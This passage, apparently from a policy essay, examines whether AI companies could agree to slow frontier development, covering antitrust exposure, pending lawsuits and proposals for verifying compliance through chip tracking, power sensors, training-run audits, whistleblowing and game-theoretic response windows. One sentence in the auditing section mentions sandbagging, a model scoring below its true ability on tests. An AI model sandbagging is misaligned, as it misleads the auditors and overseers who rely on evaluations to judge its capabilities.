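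The rule is brittle, since two programs that differ by one comma would race. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always cooperate, because each chain of simulations eventually ends in an outright cooperation. A player that always races against this program gets 1.15 on average, less than 3.

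For a conditional agreement to slow down to work between companies, each company would have to see its rival's rule for deciding whether to start a training run, proof that nobody can override that rule, and a complete list of places where the rival could train a model. A published safety policy states part of the rule. But as long as a company's board can amend the policy after a rival has slowed down, the policy doesn't prove that nobody can override the rule.

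Software that controls a data centre would come closer. It could refuse to start a large training run unless the rival's data centre was running the same software, and each company could inspect the code. But this would bind a company only if it had no other computing power.

A threshold agreement is a cruder version of the conditional commitment in Tennenholtz's game. All the companies sign the same text, which binds each company only if the others have signed. The companies then rely on courts rather than code to enforce the commitment, and an American court might find the agreement illegal.

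### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, American courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects, including price fixing, dividing up a market and bare restrictions on output. If a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

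The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because competitors would be agreeing to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. If the court called it a naked restraint, a safety justification would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. One expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

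Antitrust risk also depends on the form of the agreement. In Holland & Knight's comparison, a joint promise to slow capability development looks much riskier than an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timeline, but the safer agreement does not commit the companies to slow down. A signed text, an exact limit and a penalty make a promise to slow down credible to a rival, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output. The knowledge-sharing pact might be even riskier, because a laggard that stays out of a line of business in return for something valuable may be dividing the market with the leader.

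Existing protections cover cooperation on safety better than cooperation on speed:

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research ventures get the rule of reason, and those that notify the government face only single damages | Most limits on the members' other research |
| 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity | Sharing technical information about threats and defences | Development pace, capabilities and release dates |
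| Business review letter from the Department of Justice (DOJ) | The department's current enforcement intentions towards a specific plan | Private lawsuits and a later change of view |

Companies that agree to slow down risk private lawsuits. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were facing one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses them of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The claim is unproven, and chief executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can normally collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing may deter a company from signing an agreement to slow down.

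An agreement that would break antitrust law doesn't become legal just because officials host the talks or quietly approve of the result. In 1940 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies that had propped up prices. If a law required every developer to slow down, each would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals. The law would also bind developers that prefer not to join an agreement. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law even if they couldn't lawfully agree among themselves to do what it requires. A statutory exemption from antitrust law would leave the agreement voluntary but could protect its members from private lawsuits, which agency guidance can't do.

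Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In the four-developer example, a voluntary slowdown protects nobody from competition, because the developer outside the agreement gains most. It could protect the signatories if they also obtained rules that kept newcomers out, and Ferguson objected to that combination of regulation and exemption.

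Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials were also sceptical but left room for cooperation on safety under existing law. Stanley Woodward, who was running the DOJ's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey, published on 17 November, also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

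Congress had got further than the public debate suggested. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic also gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill, but its head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether and how its ideas on pacing could become policy language (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

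As of early December, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have given agreements to slow down specific protection. The DOJ announced AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as written for prosecutors who evaluate a company's own compliance programme. Developers that wanted to sign a threshold agreement could submit the text to the department for a business review letter before it took effect. Even a favourable answer would leave them open to lawsuits from their customers.

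## Verification: seeing a breach in time to answer it

Even if antitrust officials approved a threshold agreement, its members would still need to know whether the others were keeping to it, and to learn of any breach in time to respond.

### What outsiders can check

In the chain of matching in the first section, developer A cut its safety tests to release before B, and B then moved its release from May to March. With enough access, an inspector could confirm that A cut its tests and find out when each company trained its model and how well each model scores. The inspector might also find the May date in B's internal plans. But the inspector can't confirm from any record that B would have kept to May if A had waited, because A didn't wait.

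Intentions can't be verified, for a similar reason. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers only promises whose breach would leave evidence that someone could in principle find, which excludes promises about intentions. It would cover a promise to start no training run above a certain size before June, but not a promise to race only if necessary. An order for chips or an internal memo may hint at a company's intentions, but the company can change its mind the next day.

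According to the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it helps a verifier to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Most research on such verification concerns treaties between states, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that many of the methods also suit domestic regulation. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, but nobody can order a great power to do so. Companies making a voluntary deal would have to write the inspectors' right of access into the contract.

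Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do what it declared?
2. Did the declared work follow the rules?
3. Did the developer do anything else in its known data centres?
4. Does it have data centres that nobody knows about?

A determined cheater will look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheater will build one, and the whole system will have only a 20% chance of catching the breach.

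### Counting chips and computing power

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard and check that nobody had gathered thousands of them at an undeclared site. This is harder for chips that companies bought before the inspections began. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, but may not reveal ones that are underground or disguised. A developer could also spread its training over many small sites, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that this would reduce efficiency only slightly.

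Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that record power use and other physical measurements. If a data centre has declared work that should take 60% of its capacity but draws power as if it were running at 95%, inspectors have a reason to ask what else it is running.

The measurements are imprecise, which matters more when a company has many chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips and inspectors can account for all but 5% of their use. That leaves 50,000 chips, and Harack and colleagues say the largest models of 2025 took tens of thousands to train. The developer could therefore train a model that size within the margin of error, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips each year.

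In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but that researchers still had to solve several problems in interpreting the readings. High precision might require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### Auditing a training run

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer hands over its code, its data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The auditor reruns a few randomly chosen stretches on trusted chips and checks whether the results roughly match. A developer might be able to forge records of a run it never carried out, so the auditor also needs tests for forgery, which are still incomplete. The audit also misses any run the developer didn't declare.

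Network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, could help find undeclared runs in a known data centre. But manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips before taps could record all the traffic. Taps placed further away are easier to install but capture less of it.

The chips themselves could also keep signed records of their work. This would give auditors the most precise view, but it relies on security features that researchers have often broken. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion, so owners would be reluctant to replace insecure chips with better ones.

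Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They think companies or states might build and install verification devices outside the chips within months if they tried hard, although nobody knows what this would cost at scale. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run. But the two reviews share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate teams had written them.

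Auditors can already test what a finished model can do, with less new equipment. But a developer may give them a weaker model than its best, or a model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score is therefore more reliable evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't.

### Evaluators and employees

An evaluator embedded in a company can see things that a power meter doesn't record, such as the plan for the next model, the tests that staff have skipped, and how much the company's researchers rely on an unreleased model. The evaluator can also ask an engineer why a run started early. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), before such arrangements existed, developers generally let evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not inspect its training data, algorithms or weights.

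An evaluator sees only the systems and people that a company makes available, so the company could hide a project by running it on a separate system or limiting it to a few employees whom the evaluator never meets. The evaluator's assignment may also be unsuited to checking a slowdown, as it is for OpenAI's four assessors. To check one, an evaluator would mainly need to see how much computing power each project receives, which is less sensitive than the content of the research. In early December 2026, the first arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic were less than two months old, too new to show whether an evaluator could catch a company hiding a training run.

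Protected reporting by staff can address all four of Baker and colleagues' questions, because employees may know about hidden data centres as well as false records. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%. A company planning a breach would therefore involve only a few people it trusted, who would also be less likely than the average employee to report it.

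Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reports and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer can't easily keep a witness quiet. Employees could also see, in confidence, some of what their company has declared, so a technician who had worked at a site missing from the declaration would know that something was wrong. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts.

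These methods are the quickest to set up because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a careful cheater. Baker and colleagues treat reporting programmes as a full layer of verification, while Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. Automation may weaken these methods further, since a company whose models do most of its research needs fewer people and so has fewer potential witnesses.

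### Why a pause becomes harder to police

How quickly inspectors must find a breach depends on how soon the cheater could benefit from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works this out for two states, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause capability research for 36 months and continue safety research.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and moving 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower will need more than six months to draw level, because diffusion adds only 0.4 a month once the gap has halved.

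If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.8/6, or 13.3%) and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops (0.8/0.2, or 4). This gives about 12 months, twice the original lag.

Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, has the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. Gan fitted the model to both figures, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months are an assumption. In the model, diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress for the two figures to be consistent.

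During the pause both sides stay where they are, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. If the follower in the simple example breaks the agreement after one year, its own research brings 0.4 units a month and it catches up in 8.2 months. If it breaks the agreement after two years, it catches up in 5.2 months. The full model gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

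The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. It is the time left to answer a secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. The window shrinks throughout the pause, even though tests of the two sides' models would show the same gap as on the first day.

### What it costs to deter a breach

In Gan's main example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other state doesn't find out in time. If the other state does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. If the probability of being found out in time is *p*, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once *p* reaches 32%.

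Evidence of a breach turns up at random, at a rate that depends on how much the states spend on monitoring. For a 32% chance of finding evidence within a 12-month window, the rate must average 0.032 findings a month while a breach is under way. A shorter window requires a higher rate. Each state pays 27 times the monthly rate for monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing, so the highest rate they will accept is 0.056. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance, a period Gan calls the critical window.

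| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that the states could still deter each other, but both would rather race than pay for it. Several changes move the date:

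- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. Even then monitoring hasn't failed. So little of the pause remains that it would end before a cheater could catch up, and the game no longer applies.
- If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can't begin.
- If the leader needs two months to restart, the last date is month 10.9.
- If both sides do equal safety research during the pause and can verify it, the pause is worth more to them and holds through month 25.5.

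Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. The states would need 0.19 findings a month to bring this down to 10% at the start of the pause. That would lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The dates also depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, some of which have no evidence behind them. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the leader's opportunity to cheat always lasts 12 months. If growing computing power shortens that period too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every date.

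The risks are much higher in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the first six months, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough that the leader's threat to race is believable.

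Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds, the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, because it has much greater research capacity and restarts when the pause ends. The breach would matter as much as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

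### Two companies on the same clock

Companies near the frontier are more alike than Gan's two states, so the window is usually shorter. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. That is shorter than the critical window, so the two couldn't begin an agreement at the original monitoring cost, though they could at half that cost.

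If the two sides are level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so cooperation depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. At the original cost, no agreement is possible if six months is enough, but cooperation holds through month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. A short lead probably matters less between companies than between hostile states, since a company that falls behind can still sell its models and try again. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on deployment lags reflects the same idea for firms, that pacing can survive some secrecy as long as a hidden advance isn't worth too much.

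An agreement could also gain time by limiting new chips. Baker and colleagues mention rules on making and acquiring AI hardware as a costly way to do this. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. But a company may find it harder to stop buying chips than to postpone a training run, because it also needs chips to serve its customers.

### Secrets that inspections expose

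In Gan's model, monitoring uses resources, but inspections can also reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Without that risk, a state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections, so the fear alone can't explain why agreements are rare.

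Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large advantage. If no inspection can meet both requirements, the states can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and outsiders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage without letting inspectors in.

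AI companies have similar reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspector checking that a training run is within an agreed limit may also learn how the company trains its models efficiently. Access to the weights is riskier, since a thief could copy the whole model. A company that refuses an inspection may be hiding a breach or just protecting a trade secret, and its rival can't easily tell which.

Suppose a slowdown is worth 5 to a company and racing is worth 2. An undetected breach would bring it 8, and a detected one 2. Inspections then have to catch at least half of all breaches, and the company will accept them only if they cost it no more than 3 in lost secrets. The figures below are invented:

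| Inspection | Chance of catching a breach | Secrets lost to human inspectors | Secrets lost if only the test result leaves the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 60% | 4 | 1 |
| Thorough | 80% | 7 | 2 |

With human inspectors, no level of inspection works, because the light inspection catches too little and the moderate and thorough ones expose too much. If an inspection reveals only its result, both the moderate and thorough ones are acceptable.

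To achieve something like the last column, Harack proposes computing methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another. The developer's hardware first produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The developer later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A computer there checks that the data match the commitment, runs the test and reports whether the developer passed. The test can also stay secret, so the developer can't prepare a model for it.

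Simpler versions already exist. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several organisations can inspect a program together and run it on one another's private data. They used confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Baker and colleagues also expect skilled attackers could break current versions. An AI company may need protection from such attackers even if its agreement is only with other companies, because foreign intelligence services might want its models too.

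Limited disclosure also can't reveal a data centre that the developer never mentioned. And someone has to turn the rule into a test a computer can run, which is fairly easy for "no training run above this size" and very hard for "no model that is too dangerous".

### A minimum test

In 1989 an American government assessment of START, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. An agreement between AI developers should pass a similar minimum test. If one developer cheats, the others must be able to detect the breach, identify who committed it, and respond before the cheater's advantage is decisive.

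Working out who is responsible for a breach can take as long as detecting it. If inspectors find an oversized training run in a rented data centre, the customer, the cloud provider or both may be at fault. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that failing to report one counts against them. Other states may also be unsure whether a company acted for its government, and may assume that it did. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. When the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors can ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand that the data centre pause work, but each step leaves less time to respond.

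Suppose detection takes three months, attribution two and restarting a training programme another two, for a total of seven months. With Gan's figures, the agreement passes the test at month 12, when the window is 8.6 months, and barely passes at month 18, when it is 7.1. It fails at month 24, even though inspections are no slower. A long pause therefore needs either inspections that get faster over time or a restart date early enough that a late breach can't succeed.

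Occasional visits are much too slow. If evaluators spent six weeks a year inside a company, a breach that began the day after they left could go unseen for 46 weeks. Even if rivals had 12 months to respond to a breach, they would then have about six weeks left to work out what had happened and restart their own training, unless they had learned of it earlier from an employee or from power meter readings.
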